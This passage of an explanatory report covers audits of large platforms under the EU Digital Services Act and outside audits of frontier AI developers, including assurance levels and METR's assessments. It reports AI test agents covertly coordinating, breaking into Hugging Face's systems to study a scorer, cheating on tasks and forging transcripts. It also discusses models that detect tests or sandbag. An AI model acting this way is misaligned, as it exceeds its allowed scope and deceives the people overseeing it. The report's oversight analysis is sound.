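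FTI's report is dated 27 August 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). X declined to carry out the recommendations on risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. The last point is fair for a question such as how to assess the "Reach" policy, but it doesn't explain why X couldn't show its auditors a document it said it had.

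For the second round, X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which examined the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. All its other conclusions were positive or positive with comments, though KPMG reports that the overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. X's latest audit therefore omits the earlier negative findings on risk, although BDO did not find that X had fixed the problems.

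Albert believes X chose BDO because it could expect BDO to withhold its opinion. Albert infers this from the timing and from BDO's membership of an industry group that recommends doing so. Changing auditors is lawful, and some other EU laws require companies to do it regularly so that auditors don't get too close to their clients. AliExpress, a Chinese shopping platform, was the only other first-round service to change auditors.

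On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but had not yet decided on X's handling of risks. The independent audit did play some part in the dispute. In the full decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published, the European Commission (2026) responds to a claim by X about the audit's conclusions.

The European Commission later accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches, which includes another external audit. This time X must carry out all the auditor's recommendations, so it can't respond as it did to FTI. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had considered X's audit measures insufficient. Before accepting the plan, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account.

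### Should auditors stay silent during an investigation?

The European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that includes BDO, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, advised auditors in a position paper that they should often give no conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including the main duties on risk and the protection of minors, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's.

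The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen, so they can't be sure their own is sufficient. Albert suspects they also fear legal or professional trouble if they approve something the Commission later finds unlawful. Financial auditors also issue disclaimers when they lack evidence, and a disclaimer is better than unfounded approval.

Holznagel argues that the act doesn't allow auditors to skip obligations that are under investigation. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for such obligations. A platform can remove confidential material from the public report, but the auditor must still do the assessment. An auditor might have an excuse if the platform refused to cooperate, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel also considers a company's right not to incriminate itself, but that right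 is limited and the auditors didn't invoke it.

His objection is persuasive, because an auditor can never be sure that nobody else holds contrary evidence. FTI's willingness to reach conclusions about X suggests that an auditor could give its conclusion on the evidence it has seen and state that the Commission may know more. The Commission had not formally settled the question when Albert wrote, after the second round of audits.

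The harm from auditors giving no conclusion is easiest to see at Meta. The European Commission opened its investigation of the company in April 2024, and EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessment that year. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to properly assess the risk of scam adverts, including AI-generated videos or images of public figures who appeared to recommend investments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. But an auditor with access to Meta's staff and data could have looked into the problem two years earlier, when a public warning would have been more useful to the people losing money.

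### Better compliance or easier audits?

Some of the improvement in KPMG's figures is probably real. Many first-round findings concerned specific omissions that a company can correct, such as a missing translation or an incomplete table. Meta (2024), for example, responded to its first audit by promising to work on gaps in its transparency reports, including the lack of a breakdown of moderation by violation type. Across all services, negative conclusions on that kind of reporting fell from 31 to 22 per cent. Auditors also became much harsher about some duties, such as telling people the outcome of reports they had submitted, which would be unlikely if auditors had simply lowered their standards.

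The totals are nevertheless a poor measure of progress, because KPMG's percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose auditors examine 100 obligations and give 72 positive conclusions, 17 with comments and 11 negative ones. The next year nothing changes at the platforms, but the Commission opens investigations and the auditors reach no conclusion on five of the obligations that had negative ones. Of the remaining 95 conclusions, 76 per cent are positive and 6 per cent negative. That would reproduce the whole fall in KPMG's percentage of negative conclusions and more than half of the rise in positive ones. KPMG doesn't give the figures needed to work out how much of the real change arose this way, but X's results show that it can happen.

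Platforms can also affect which obligations auditors count. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* (2024) notes that some platforms decided that certain parts of the act imposed no obligations on them, and treated those parts as outside the audit. The second round also included four services that had no first-round results for comparison.

A fairer comparison would follow the 17 services that kept the same auditor, count every disclaimer, and separate duties to publish or document from duties to reduce harm. A rising score is reasonable evidence of better compliance with duties to publish or document, but for duties to reduce harm it may only mean that the platform has better paperwork. Liberties, a European civil-liberties organisation, compared the platforms' first two sets of published reports and found no meaningful change in how they describe and address threats to elections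 and public debate. Negative conclusions on recommender systems have disappeared, but this is weak evidence that those systems have become safer, since the largest audit firms had declined to give any assurance about how they work.

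## How are the developers of the most capable AI models audited?

Small teams of AI researchers have done most of the outside checks on frontier developers, whereas accounting firms dominate the platform audits. Illinois won't require developers to hire an auditor until 2028, so the companies have taken part voluntarily and negotiated the terms, including what the researchers may publish.

### Why auditors look beyond the model

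An auditor may correctly find that a developer's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. That finding may still give a poor idea of the risk, because the developer's own engineers may be using a more capable model with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole.

They describe several ways to make this mistake. A developer has many models and versions at once, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. The developer can also loosen a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit, so that the system in use is no longer the one the auditor tested. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does harm over a long task made up of many small steps. And a company may protect its public product well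 but its model weights badly. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If a developer can account for only 85 per cent of the computing power it used last year, the rest may reflect poor records, or it may have gone into training a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor. The auditor can learn from minutes and interviews who has the authority to delay a release and whether anyone has ever used it.

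Models can also do harm before their release. In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that such agents act against their developers' intentions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

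Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Length and rough cost | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
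| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API (a connection for sending it queries), some internal documents, a few key staff | Most of what the company says | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to the main systems, full safety documents, records of computing use and past incidents, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
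| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, and anything else the auditor asks for | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several independent teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

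Suppose a developer states that its new model can't carry out serious cyberattacks alone. At AAL-1, the auditor runs tests for three weeks and reports finding no such ability. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the developer's own tests, checks that the tested model is the one customers use, and reads the record of the decision to release it. This would expose a developer that had reported only its best results, but the auditor could still miss a secret second model. An AAL-3 auditor would watch major training runs as they happened and would probably find that model. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an AI safety agreement.

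Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that the leading companies could include, for example, any that produced a system in the past year within three months of the best available. They don't recommend the upper two levels yet, and their dates for those levels depended on large investments starting soon.

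These recommendations are modest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit, because the auditor relies so heavily on the company's word. Several of the researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and would gain influence if such audits became normal. But most of these organisations' work so far gets a low grade under the paper's own scheme.

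For example, METR's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release was roughly AAL-1. METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

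### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

In its next, much more in-depth project at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because safety work and regulation may not keep up if AI helps to build better AI ever faster.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

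METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration is even less certain. But its researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't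 explain the acceleration.

By the definitions above, this assessment had the length and interviews of an AAL-2 audit but covered only one question. It also made a measurement without judging the result against a criterion. METR's companion review was closer to an audit in that respect, because it compared Anthropic's conclusions with a warning threshold the company had set for itself.

### What Anthropic's public risk report left out

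METR had criticised Anthropic's risk reports before. In May 2026, it found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were imprecise.

For the August report, METR could compare the public version with a private one, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's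 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

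Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

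Anthropic has a serious reason for the cuts, since publishing its methods could speed up the race that worries METR. But they also protect its lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular cut serves. Readers lose a lot because METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the cuts included the analysis of what might slow progress down, so the public knows that METR found no clear bottleneck but not why it reached that conclusion.

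Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report but thinks Congress should see the full version, by subpoena if needed. The Illinois law wouldn't solve this problem, because it gives the state no explicit right to an unredacted audit.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that both sides had agreed on:

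1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they give, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The agents were taking a hacking test in which each was supposed to work alone. Some of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and many agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through software meant for something else, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

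OpenAI had asked for the seventh question, which was fair given the impossible tasks, though its answer could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The inquiry's exclusions matter more. The researchers did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. They also had to leave out the agents' use of similar message boards since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period investigated. The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but it can't show whether OpenAI managed the risk properly.

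OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI provided 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The extra time also allowed the researchers to correct at least one mistake. Until the third visit, they thought a word the agents often used was the name of a project phase, but it was the name of one of the agents.

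The researchers couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they describe as significantly worse than a human researcher's. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of which had taken part in the incident. Nothing in their report suggests that it concealed what those copies did, but a model may well miss the same things as its copies.

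OpenAI didn't pay for the inquiry but supplied about $400,000 worth of AI use. It could redact non-public information, and it limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30; the researchers' private report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release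 and talk to staff, which evaluators brought in only for a pre-release test cannot do. Embedded evaluators could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have completely blocked METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions.

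| METR's work, 2026 | Time | Main evidence | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days of model access | Anthropic's own scores and answers, a few tests | Could edit the summary |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, talks with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information |
| Misalignment review | Short review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or block it |
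| Research acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information |

Other arrangements are at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's pilot, announced in November, has narrower terms.

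Evaluators embedded in a company may gradually adopt its outlook, a risk known as cultural capture. They share an office with its staff, hear its reasons every day and may hope to work there later. They also need the company to keep inviting them. METR was unusually frank about this in its Hugging Face report, writing that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that it didn't want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though METR stands by its conclusions.

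METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is evidence that evaluators can work closely with a company and still report unwelcome findings. But readers can't tell whether an evaluator softened or left out other criticisms. Companies could make this less likely by regularly changing the evaluators who work on site and letting a second team read the same evidence, though both measures would expose confidential information to more people.

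Money could create a similar dependence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. If some of Anthropic's money pays Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, the auditee will again be paying its auditor. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially if they trust the models.

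### Models that recognise a test

A capable AI model may detect that a task looks artificial and behave better than usual, so auditors can't rely on their usual assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1 of 200 obvious tests and in 12 of 200 tasks that look like real work. An auditor who ran only the obvious tests would report a rate of 0.5 per cent instead of 6 per cent.

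A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does this on a test of hacking skills, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. Repeating the test won't help if the model recognises it every time.

Auditors can look for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning before OpenAI released the model. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and it revealed many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI fill in a checklist to make sure that nothing about the model made the results misleading. However, a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the checklist works only if the company answers honestly. METR expected the approach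 to need considerable work as models improved.

The Hugging Face inquiry also showed that an auditor can't automatically trust a log that the model was able to alter. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, so they developed a method of making a transcript show one command when they had run another. The researchers found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the cases they noticed were small trials, though they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Because the agents knew they were taking a test, the incident is weak evidence about how often models would do this in ordinary work.

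Auditors can make their tests more realistic, but the model may get better at spotting them. Auditors can also compare test results with records of how the developer's staff use the model day to day, provided the company stores those records where the model can't change them. Only an auditor with access to both the company and the model can make that comparison.

### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

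METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. Because METR has seen inside several companies, it can compare them. But it is a small non-profit, and if it overlooks a kind of risk, most of the leading developers and some of their regulators may overlook it too. Few other teams could repeat its work. The new funding may help, but training people who understand both frontier models and auditing will take time.

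The work also needs a lot of computing power. The six-day Hugging Face inquiry used $400,000 worth of AI, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. An evaluator could afford few such inquiries if it had to pay for the AI use itself, but accepting it free makes the evaluator dependent on the company's generosity.

Financial auditors can judge a company's accounts against common rules, but frontier AI developers still write most of their own thresholds and negotiate auditors' access case by case. In September 2026, Anthropic said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Even an exact threshold would need an agreed method of measurement. If a law required extra safeguards once AI had doubled the pace of a company's research, two competent auditors could disagree about whether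 it applied to Anthropic, where estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A shared set of tests would let one auditor check another's results, but developers could train their models to pass the tests. Brundage and colleagues would therefore standardise the process and the form of the report, and let auditors choose their own tests and follow up whatever they find.
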